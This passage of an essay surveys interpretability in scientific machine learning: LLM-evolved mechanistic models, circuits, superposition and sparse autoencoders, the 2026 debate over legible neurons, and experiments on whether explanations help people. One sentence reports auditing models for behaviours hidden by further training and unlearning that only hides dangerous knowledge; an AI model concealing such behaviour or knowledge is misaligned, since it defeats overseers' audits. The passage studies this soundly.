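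In one test, the researchers took a published simulation of how the kidneys regulate potassium and replaced its account of the hormone aldosterone with a constant. The system had to find a mechanism to replace the constant, using data from only four combinations of diet, each measured at five times. In every run it settled on a narrow family of mechanisms very similar to the original one. This result is less impressive if the language model's training data included the original simulation, which seems quite possible because the simulation was published in 2022.

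In another test, they asked the system to improve the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations from 1952 that describes how currents through a neuron's membrane produce electrical spikes. The data were ten recordings of real neurons. Across ten runs, the best programs nearly always added a slow potassium current. A neuroscientist can immediately derive predictions from this addition. Such a current builds up while the neuron fires and makes further firing harder, so the spikes should come further and further apart, and blocking the current should make the neuron keep up its initial rate for longer.

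Many of the best programs also added another current, but the choice of current varied, and several choices explained the recordings about equally well. Breiman described the same problem with regression variables. Wahl and colleagues see their system's ability to reveal such ties as a strength. A stripped-down version that kept only one program at a time found programs that fitted slightly better, but its user would have seen only one mechanism, with no indication that others explained the recordings about as well.

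Psychologists have taken up the method quickly because they already write many of their theories as short programs. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) used a language model to evolve programs that predict how three species choose between rewarded options. The programs predicted better than the best models written by people, but they report that a simple neural network did significantly better than either. The trade-off between readability and accuracy found in models of neurons therefore remains here. The programs were also better when the prompt described the data and suggested a standard theory of learning from rewards. Such a prompt probably makes the programs easier for psychologists to read, but it may also keep the search close to what psychologists already believe.

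Other systems use neural networks as an intermediate step. *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations* presents SPICE, which fits recurrent neural networks to people's behaviour in order to find equations with few terms.

### Code that reads well and is wrong

A model can't be interpretable just because it consists of code, since anyone can write out a neural network as code too. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) nevertheless calls models of this kind "inherently interpretable" for that reason. Even readable code doesn't guarantee that a reader will notice what it does.

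Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, found that programs written by a language model may use information a person didn't have yet to predict that person's choice. One easily overlooked cause is how the programming language Python numbers the items in a list. Position 0 is the first item and position −1 is the last. A program that looks up the previous trial at position t − 1 works correctly from the second trial onwards, but on the first trial, where t is 0, it fetches the last trial of the whole experiment.

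The DisCo system checks that a program's predictions don't depend on later data by altering that data and making sure the earlier predictions stay the same. It also rejects programs that use the choice they are supposed to predict. Without these checks, the programs broke such rules more often, and their parameters were less consistently related to separate psychological measures of the same people.

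Parameters can be misleading even when the program is sound. Suppose a model multiplies each reward by a person's "sensitivity" and then by their "consistency" in choosing. If only the product affects the predictions, the model makes the same predictions for someone with a sensitivity of 2 and a consistency of 3 as for someone with 6 and 1. A psychologist who compared people's sensitivities would be comparing arbitrary numbers. DisCo detects parameters that are strongly correlated or hardly vary between people, and prompts the language model to merge or remove them.

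The models were still competitive under these restrictions. Kwon and colleagues scored them by the BIC, which combines the error with a penalty for each parameter; lower scores are better. In a planning task, the models their method developed from a standard hand-written one averaged 221, compared with 255 for the better of two hand-written models. In a memory task, the method's best average was 52, compared with 62.

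### Whether a short formula is an intelligible one

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* likens interpretability to description length, the length of the shortest complete description of a model. It uses a separate term, explainability, for the ability to connect a model to existing knowledge. Length is convenient because software can measure it. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) studies programs that predict how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors. It measures each program's simplicity by the operations and quantities in its code, then analyses the simplest programs that fit well, rather than the best-fitting ones, as hypotheses about the players.

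But a very short formula can be as hard to reason with as the ten-layer zigzag network, whose slope at a given point nobody could see without calculating. An example from mathematics is the rule

next x = 4x(1 − x).

A single step of the formula is easy to understand, since the result rises until x reaches one half and then falls. But after ten steps, a starting value of 0.300 becomes 0.04, while 0.301 becomes 0.62. Models of learning could well contain formulas like this, because they apply the same update after every trial.

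A long model can be easier to understand than a short one if its parts are familiar. The improved neuron simulations run to hundreds of lines, but most of those lines describe currents that neuroscientists have studied for decades. A penalty on length doesn't measure familiarity, and it may favour a short expression that means nothing over a longer one that a specialist could read.

*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-Psych, a system that writes models of human judgement, designs experiments to tell them apart, recruits participants online and revises the models based on the results. In all three areas the researchers tried, its best models predicted people's answers better than leading published theories did.

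One area was people's judgments of how random a series of coin flips looks. The winning model compares how often a series switches between heads and tails with the rate a given person considers ideal. It then subtracts a penalty for unequal numbers of heads and tails and adjusts for the longest streak. Each of these ideas is easy to grasp, but the model has 17 parameters for people in general and six more for each person, whereas the most complex published theory had seven in all. A psychologist can predict that a longer streak will usually make a series look less random. But if one series has a longer streak and the other switches too rarely, which one looks more random depends on the parameters, so the psychologist has to run the model.

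The researchers tried to shorten the winning models by removing one mechanism at a time. Some mechanisms turned out to be useless. One, in another model, depended on whether a picture was in colour, although all the pictures were in colour. After a few removals, the predictions quickly got worse. In two of the three areas, the shortened models still had more parameters than any of the theories they had beaten. The accuracy seems to come from many small regularities in how people judge, as Lillicrap and Kording would expect.

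Prystawski and colleagues add that a model could be shorter than the ones people write and still "fail to provide satisfying explanations for human psychologists". In their second area, for example, participants saw up to four items with various features, such as glasses or a hat, and had to guess which item a one-word description referred to. According to the winning model, when the word fits three or four of the items, people favour the one with the fewest features or the one with the most, and avoid those in between. Anyone can use this rule to predict a choice without running the program, so that part of the model is intelligible, but psychologists still have to find out why people would avoid the items in between.

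## Reading the network's internal parts

Psychologists can read a rule from one part of an Auto-Psych model because the system writes its models as programs, with separate steps and named quantities. A trained network also works in steps, but nobody has named the quantities that pass between them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what those quantities are. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as explaining how networks work by uncovering their causal mechanisms.

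An internal feature is a pattern that a network has learned to represent in its neurons' activity, such as the presence of a wheel in a photograph. A circuit is a group of internal features and the weights that connect them. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described circuits in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. One of its neurons, which responds to cars, has positive weights from neurons that detect windows in the upper part of its field and wheels in the lower part, and negative weights where these positions are reversed. Anyone who knows this can predict that the neuron will respond less to an upside-down car.

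Such a description might fit only by coincidence, so researchers test it by intervening in the network. In an ablation they switch a part off, and in patching they replace its value with the value it had on another input. Suppose someone thinks the first hidden neuron of the two-input example carries the amount by which x₁ exceeds x₂. Switching it off should change the output at (3, 1) from 2 to 0 and leave the output at (1, 3) unchanged, and it does. At (10, 1) the neuron's value is 9, and copying that value into the run on (3, 1) changes the output to 9, as expected.

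Interventions also reveal parts that are readable but don't affect the output. If the network had a third hidden neuron that computed x₁ + x₂ with an output weight of zero, an observer could describe the neuron perfectly, but switching it off would not change the network's output.

### A network that adds on a dial

Neel Nanda and colleagues gave a nearly complete account of a small trained network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The network, a one-layer transformer, adds numbers modulo 113, which means that the numbers start again at 0 after 112, like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs but got the others wrong. Much later it began to get the others right too, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

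Nobody had told the network how to add. Nanda and colleagues found that it had learned to turn numbers into angles. Imagine a dial with a hand that moves k/113 of a full turn for each unit, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then means turning the hand twice. With w = 2πk/113, the network does this in three steps:

1. It looks up cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the first number, a, and the same for the second number, b.
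2. It combines them into the cosine and sine of the total angle. For the cosine, this amounts to cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which has its highest value, 1, when c is the right answer.

One dial would be enough if the network computed without error, but some wrong answers score nearly as high as the right one. At frequency 14, eight units move the hand 112/113 of a turn, almost back to where it started. The network therefore uses five frequencies and adds up the scores. For 100 + 20, with all five counted equally, the scores of three possible answers are:

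| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 15 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The researchers confirmed this in several ways. Both the weights that look up the numbers and the weights that produce the scores consist almost entirely of waves at a few frequencies. Most hidden neurons are well described by a short formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Sums of cosines like those in the table account for about 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When the researchers removed the five frequencies from the network, it did no better than chance. When they removed nearly all the others, it did slightly better than before, so what their account left out was mostly noise.

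This network passes the qualitative prediction test, even though its weights don't resemble anything a person would write. For example, someone who knows the algorithm can predict that damaging the frequency of 35 will make it harder for the network to tell 7 from 15, because that frequency separates them best.

The account describes what the hidden neurons compute together but not how ReLUs multiply sines and cosines, as Yip and colleagues (2024) pointed out. They explained the multiplication as a way of approximating an integral by a sum. The account also doesn't apply to every network that does the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues found that modest changes to the network's design can lead training to a different algorithm, which averages the two positions on the dial instead of adding the angles. This algorithm's scores, unlike the first's, are weaker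 for some differences between a and b. Researchers can tell which explanation applies to a network only by inspecting its insides.

Nanda and colleagues also had an advantage that scientists often lack. They already knew what function the network computed, and mathematicians had long used waves to study arithmetic of this kind. A biologist with a network trained on proteins knows neither the function nor what mathematics to look for.

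### More concepts than neurons

In larger networks, researchers often could not say what a single neuron represented. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of their activity. Two neurons, for instance, can hold three concepts if their directions are 120° apart:

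A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

A later neuron reads a concept by multiplying the two activities by the numbers in that concept's direction, adding the products and applying a ReLU. If only B is present, the sums for A, B and C are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns these into the correct values of 0, 1 and 0. If A and B are both present, each gives 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together. But someone looking only at the first neuron can't tell B from C, because its activity is −0.5 for both.

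A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. If two neurons store two concepts as (1, 1) and (1, −1), the concepts have orthogonal directions, but both neurons respond to both concepts. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three alternatives to superposition. Someone trying to read the network could separate these concepts by rotating the axes, but no rotation can separate concepts in superposition.

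### Sparse autoencoders

If networks pack concepts together in this way, researchers have to unpack them first. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the activity of the first into a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. In its basic form it computes

h = ReLU(Ex + b) and x̂ = Dh + c,

where x is the list of activities, h is the longer list, x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from h, and E, D, b and c are parameters. Training minimises

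|x − x̂|² + λ Σ hᵢ.

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding and the second penalises using many entries of h at once. As *Methodological disaster zone* explains, each column of D is a candidate direction for one internal feature, and h gives the strength of each one. For the activity (−0.5, 0.87) in the example above, an autoencoder that has learned the three directions should detect only B. With λ = 0.1 it gives B a strength of 0.95 rather than 1, because the last 0.05 would add more to the second term than it would remove from the first.

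*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a one-layer language model and divided the activity of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including some for DNA sequences and Hebrew text. Anthropic, where the researchers worked, then extended the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. That study, published in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, is explicitly based on superposition and the assumption that concepts are directions. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Such a strong intervention shows that the direction affects the output, but is weaker evidence of what the direction does at ordinary strengths.

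The rebuilt activity is also inaccurate enough to weaken a language model's predictions. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that a model running on it usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Bushnaq thinks readers easily miss this because papers report the damage as a small rise in the loss, and the last small reductions in loss take the most computation to achieve.

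The penalty can favor the wrong description. Suppose A and B often occur together. Their sum is (0.5, 0.87), which has length 1. If an autoencoder represents A and B separately, the penalty applies to a total strength of 2, but if it adds a new direction for the pair, the penalty applies to a strength of only 1. It may therefore learn a single concept, "A with B", that the first network never used. Related distortions occur in practice. Chanin and colleagues (2024) found features for words starting with a certain letter that did not respond to some of those words, because a more specific feature was active instead. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained large autoencoders on the same activity from different random starting points, and only about 30% of the features matched.

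Sparse autoencoders have produced plausible internal features even for networks with random weights, and the usual overall scores often fail to distinguish these from the features of trained networks. Saliency maps had a similar problem, since some looked much the same after the network was scrambled. Some of what a reader recognises in the features may come from the text fed into the network rather than from anything the network has learned.

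In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a language model. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's activity fitted to labelled examples, did almost perfectly, even on kinds of request that were not in its training data. A single sparse autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on new kinds of request. The team decided to give sparse autoencoder research lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published in December 2025, describes its wider move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards solving specific problems. AxBench, a benchmark from the same year, likewise found that simple methods beat sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts and at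 steering a model's output.

These results are a bigger problem for engineers than for scientists. A probe detects harmful requests because someone has already labelled examples of them, whereas a scientist may want to find a concept that nobody has thought to label. But if so many features depend on the random start, a scientist who finds a new one needs independent evidence that the network uses it.

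### Training for short circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid the unpacking. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing almost all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron connected to only a few others. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could still do each of 20 simple tasks. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

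One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit uses two neurons, one that is active at any quotation mark and one that has a different value for each type. An attention step, which carries information from one position in a text to another, uses the first neuron's value to locate the opening mark. It then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The models could still do the tasks when the researchers replaced everything outside such circuits with its average value, but not when they replaced only the circuits this way.

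Another circuit computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted from this that a long text would dilute the average and make the model underestimate the depth, and it did. Nothing in the model's ordinary performance had suggested this weakness. This is the kind of supported qualitative prediction that makes a model intelligible, though it covers only a tiny part of what the model does.

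According to Gao and colleagues, such models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary ones of the same ability, so the method is impractical for building a leading model. A scientist with a small dataset and a narrow question might still find the computation manageable.

### The dispute over neurons

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had worked on *Zoom In* and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata rejects the reason for unpacking networks, arguing that researchers misread the evidence for superposition and that most neurons are legible as they are.

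According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier* (2026), the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 turned out to respond to a V shape that cats and cars share. The example that introduced superposition was a circuit in which the network seemed to store its car concept across several dog neurons, from which later neurons would recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers it, and knows of no other published circuit of this form.

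InceptionV1's last layer had seemed almost entirely unreadable. Cammarata blames weak tools and flaws in the network's design. With design improvements that later became standard, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions that differ in size by a factor of 300. If superposition were the cause, one would expect smaller networks to pack more unrelated concepts into each neuron. Instead, their neurons stood for broader concepts. For example, a smaller network had a neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had separate neurons for several types of car. This seems to be the essay's best evidence, because the two explanations predict different results.

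The evidence for language models is rougher. Neurons in these models can have negative as well as positive activity, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata warns that the new percentages depend on how much weak activity one counts and what one regards as a single job.

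That second choice gives the interpreter a lot of freedom. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls such growth recursive generalization. The growth makes sense to someone who has watched it happen during training, but a person who knew only that the neuron detects "iy" would not have predicted the last step. People are good at finding connections after the fact, so a label needs to be tested on cases its author hasn't seen.

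*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with Cammarata as a co-author, reports such tests on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many separate groups of neurons. When Tigges, Kowal and colleagues switched off the least active 92.2% of these neurons on every token, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They found that most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

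AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given only a description, another language model could distinguish random text from passages in which the neuron fires with 95% accuracy. It could also write passages that made the neuron fire more strongly than any passage in a 10-billion-token collection. In a third test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activity with values guessed from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, measured against the most that such a repair could achieve.

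The accuracy is less impressive than it looks for rare events. Suppose that a neuron fires in 3% of passages and that the judge is wrong 5% of the time whether or not it fires. Out of 10,000 passages, the judge will pick 285 in which the neuron fires and 485 in which it doesn't. The figures are also best for strong activity, which Tigges and colleagues consider most important in the model.

Some other work supports them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The connection is clear from the neuron's output, since it adds the word "John" in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about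 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent something related to the fact.

Older evidence suggests otherwise. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the most important neurons in AlexNet, an early image network, with principal components, the combinations of neurons whose joint activity varies most. The combinations accounted for more of what the network does, and people found them easier to interpret. Cammarata might reply that old designs are messy, but the study still suggests that a readable neuron isn't necessarily the best unit to read.

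The essay's critics doubt its importance more than its examples. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards it as little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture much and, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far. Cammarata concedes that some readers have taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

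Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% probably measure different things, which would explain the large gap between them. The 90% is the share of neurons whose job someone can describe, while the 0.01% seems to be the share of the computation anyone can explain. Someone could know what nearly every neuron does and still not understand how the network produces its output.

At the end of November, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, showed how quickly the second task grows. The study covered 23 open language models, 17 ordinary ones and six mixtures of experts, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It allowed each model the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons it had to keep on each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number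 it needs is about 20 times higher. The number rose in all four families of ordinary models:

| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

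The study also qualifies Goodfire's figure. Tigges and colleagues had left untouched one group of neurons that is active on every token. When inneratom-ai counted that group, the share of active neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the share needed to 12%, which is still small, so the claim of sparsity holds in a weaker form. But at one label per second, a person would need about 79 hours to read the labels for a single token in the largest Gemma model.

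### A signal for Alzheimer's disease

People already know a great deal about language, so language models are an odd test of scientific understanding. Goodfire has also tried to learn something new from a scientific model. In early 2026 it reported work with the biotechnology company Prima Mente, whose model Pleiades is trained on fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. The fragments' lengths and chemical marks, called methylation, carry information about the cells they came from. A classifier built on Pleiades could distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from people without it, but the researchers did not know which properties of the fragments it used.

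Goodfire and Prima Mente analysed what the model represented and found that it relied heavily on the fragments' lengths. They described fragment length as a new class of biomarker for Alzheimer's, though cancer researchers already used it as a signal. They then built a much simpler classifier from measurements people can read, including fragment length, and tested it on an independent group of people. It generalised better to that group than classifiers based on kinds of signal researchers had used before.

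As in the study of fat cells near the pancreatic islets, the result would stand even if the researchers had misread the network. Learning which quantity to measure was useful, but it doesn't show that they understood most of what Pleiades does.

Researchers do not yet know why fragment lengths differ in Alzheimer's disease. The difference might come from dying brain cells, from inflammation elsewhere in the body or from something that merely accompanies the disease. Sample handling could also cause it, because blood cells that break open after the sample is taken release long pieces of DNA. The independent group makes it less likely that the difference is a quirk of one laboratory, but doctors would need larger studies that include patients with other kinds of dementia before they could rely on the test.

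### From labels to predictions

Even if Cammarata is right and every neuron in a large network gets an accurate label, the network might be hardly more intelligible, by the standard of supported qualitative predictions, than a random forest, whose questions are all readable too. A scientist with 286,000 labelled neurons, some pushing the output one way and some the other, still couldn't tell which way the output would move.

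Labels for a network's parts make it intelligible only if a scientist also knows how the parts combine. In the two-input example, the labels "how much x₁ exceeds x₂" and "how much x₂ exceeds x₁" help because the network simply adds the two quantities. In the network for modular addition, someone could correctly label hundreds of neurons with their frequencies and never realise that the network adds. Knowing the algorithm, which is short, made that network intelligible.

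A label may also be accurate without giving a scientist new information. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes that an explanation of a language model's behaviour should be more informative than reading the prompt, and should hold for unusual inputs such as nonsense or newly invented patterns. If a neuron fires on text about Colorado, a person who has read the text already expects the model to write about Colorado, so the label adds nothing. The dilution of the bracket signal is new information, since nobody would have guessed it from reading the code.

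Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, give some evidence that labelled neurons can pass it too. Neurons helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in a model by further training, which ordinary prompts might never reveal. They also helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem only to hide it. For the simpler task of detecting harmful text, neurons chosen by their descriptions did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

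At Goodfire, however, agents wrote the descriptions and a language model used them to make the predictions. The physicist Mario Krenn fears a "dystopia of future science" in which computers find solutions that physicists cannot understand, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). He hopes that tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, will break such solutions into manageable chunks. If only agents can survey the complete account of a network, scientists may have gained only another oracle that answers questions about the network, not an understanding of it.

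Physicists say they understand a large particle detector even though no single person grasps all of it, which is one argument for saying that scientists can understand a network in the same way. But each part of the detector has somebody who can reason about it and explain to the others what will happen if it fails. If only agents can do this for a network, the agents may well understand it, while the scientists are relying on testimony. Intelligibility is relative to a group, so adding the agents to the group would settle the matter only by changing whose understanding is at issue.

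Scientists can still gain understanding from an agent that has read more than they could. An agent might go through a hundred thousand labels and report that a model estimates the depth of a list from an average, which gets diluted in long texts. A scientist can remember that explanation, test it with an intervention and apply it to a text the agent never mentioned. A reply that a certain output will rise by 4% doesn't help with the next question. Someone could find out which kind of answer scientists have been getting by asking them, without the agent's help, about inputs it hasn't discussed.

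## Experiments on whether people understand models and learn from them

Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, argues that people show their understanding of a machine-learning system by using it successfully, for example by predicting what it would do with a different input, repairing it or exploiting its weaknesses. He draws this view from de Regt and other philosophers of science. If it is right, researchers can measure understanding by setting people a task and seeing who can do it, without knowing what they are thinking.

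Some experiments test whether people can predict a model's output on new inputs, which comes close to the qualitative prediction test. Others test whether studying a model makes people better at the model's own task, such as playing chess. The choice of task matters because a person can succeed at one and fail at the other. Someone who knows that a language model underestimates the depth of brackets in long texts can predict its mistakes without being any better at counting brackets. A trainee doctor might learn to read scans by practising on a network's answers and still be unable to predict when the network will be wrong.

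### Predicting the price of an apartment

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, none of them chosen for expertise. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear regression. They could always see eight facts about each apartment. The regression used either two of these facts or all eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. The two-variable version was

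predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

For an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet, this gives $840,000. All the groups saw the same apartments, and the two versions gave the same rounded prediction for nearly all of them, so differences between the groups must come mainly from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve new ones, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. One group had no model. People who saw the two-variable formula guessed the model's predictions best. Judging from the test statistics, their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations smaller than that of the other groups, so a randomly chosen person from this group would do better than one from another group nearly three times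 out of four. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole United States, gave much the same result.

The people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at guessing, worse even than those who saw none. This regression is simulatable in Lipton's sense, because anyone with a pencil could work through an eight-term sum in a minute or two. But people evidently didn't all do the sum, and the extra numbers seem to have hindered them.

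Seeing the simple formula did not make people rely on the model more, even though most would have done better on ordinary apartments by accepting its predictions unchanged.

The most surprising result came from an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula prices it at $1,516,000, which is $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the coefficients made estimates closer to this inflated price than people who could not. The effect was fairly small, about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second. It did not appear in the third, in which 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model. In the fourth, with 800 people, it was about 0.4 standard deviations, but it disappeared when a message warned participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual.

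Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the coefficients probably distracted people from the apartment itself. They also suggest that people who could not see the coefficients may have been helped by misunderstanding the model. These people seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed that its prediction would be lower than it was. This low guess may then have pulled down their own estimate of the price.

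The researchers had used the same coefficients to choose an apartment that the model would misprice, because they could see that it put too high a value on extra bathrooms. Readable coefficients let people find a model's weaknesses, but only if they look for them, and nobody had asked the participants to look. Scientists who build models do this as part of their job, so the harm may well be smaller for them. The experiments did not test this, because all the participants were laypeople.

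### Whether explanations help people predict a model

A regression can be shown to people as it is, but a network usually needs an added explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five kinds of explanation, including LIME, on models that classified text and tabular data. In some tests, participants predicted the model's output for new inputs. In counterfactual tests, they saw an input and the model's output, then predicted the output after a change to the input. The counterfactual tests are closer to de Regt's criterion.

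Hase and Bansal found that explanations clearly helped in very few cases. LIME helped people predict a model's classifications of tabular data, and a method that compares each input with typical examples helped in the counterfactual tests. In most other cases, they could not show that the explanation made any difference.

People can do well on such tests without understanding the model. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, a person who knows the right answers can predict its outputs 90% of the time from that knowledge alone, like the physicist who predicts the heat-flow network from a knowledge of heat. Hase and Bansal guarded against this by balancing the test cases between correct and incorrect outputs. *ALMANACS* (2023), a set of tests for explanations of language models, points out that an explanation could also improve people's predictions just by arguing for the right answer, even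 if the method that produced it had no access to the model's internals.

ALMANACS also addresses the problem that a forecaster can guess a network's outputs from long familiarity with it. Its test questions differ systematically from the questions used for learning, so interpolating between known cases is not enough. A language model replaces the human participants, which makes the test easy to repeat but leaves open how well people would do. On average across all topics, none of the explanation methods tested did better than giving no explanation.

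The largest test of feature attribution on images is *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, which Julien Colin and colleagues published in 2022. They showed 1,150 people a classifier's decisions, with or without maps of the pixels that attribution methods scored highly, and then asked them to predict its decisions on new images. The maps helped in two of three settings, one where the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background and one where it sorted leaves that untrained people find hard to tell apart. No method helped in the third setting, which used a standard collection of everyday photographs.

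A likely reason is that a map shows where a network's evidence is but not what that evidence is. If the bright pixels are all in the snow behind a wolf, a viewer can infer that the network is using the snow, but if they are on the animal's head whatever the network's output, the viewer learns very little. Páez cites a 2020 study of another attribution method, which likewise found that it gave "very limited help" to people trying to predict a network's output on new images.

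People may also be able to name the reason for a decision without being able to predict the next one. Páez describes a 2021 experiment in which Jasper van der Waa and colleagues gave people a system's advice with different kinds of explanation. People who saw rules got better at identifying which factor had decided a piece of advice, but not at predicting the advice in new situations. Counterfactual explanations, of the form "the advice would have been different if this value had been lower", improved neither ability. Someone who remembers that rainfall mattered for one field may not know what effect it would have in another, so an experiment that tested only whether people could identify the reason would overestimate what they had learned.

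### Feeling that one understands

Many developers just ask users whether an explanation is clear. Hase and Bansal collected such ratings and found that they did not predict how much an explanation helped. Scientists therefore have little reason to think that the method that seems clearest to them is the most useful.

Psychologists have long known that people overrate their understanding of everyday devices. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood things such as zips, then to write out how each one works. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the same effect with machine learning, in a supervised study of 40 people and an online study of 107. Participants, who had no technical background, used SHAP scores for individual cases to judge how a model behaved overall. They also became less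 confident after the researchers examined their understanding.

In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two-variable formula were slightly more confident in the model's predictions (a quarter of a point on a five-point scale) than people who were not shown the eight-variable formula. But they followed the predictions no more closely, and the difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment. These results are weak evidence for anything except that people's reports can differ from their behavior.

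### Michie's three standards

Whether people can predict a model's output is of limited interest if the aim is to learn from the model. In 1988, the computer scientist Donald Michie set out three standards for programs that learn. The most demanding depends on what the program's users can do afterwards.

- A program meets the *weak* standard if it uses data to improve its performance on further data.
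- It meets the *strong* standard if it can also state what it has learned in explicit symbols.
- It meets the *ultra-strong* standard if people who study this statement then perform better than people who study only the data.

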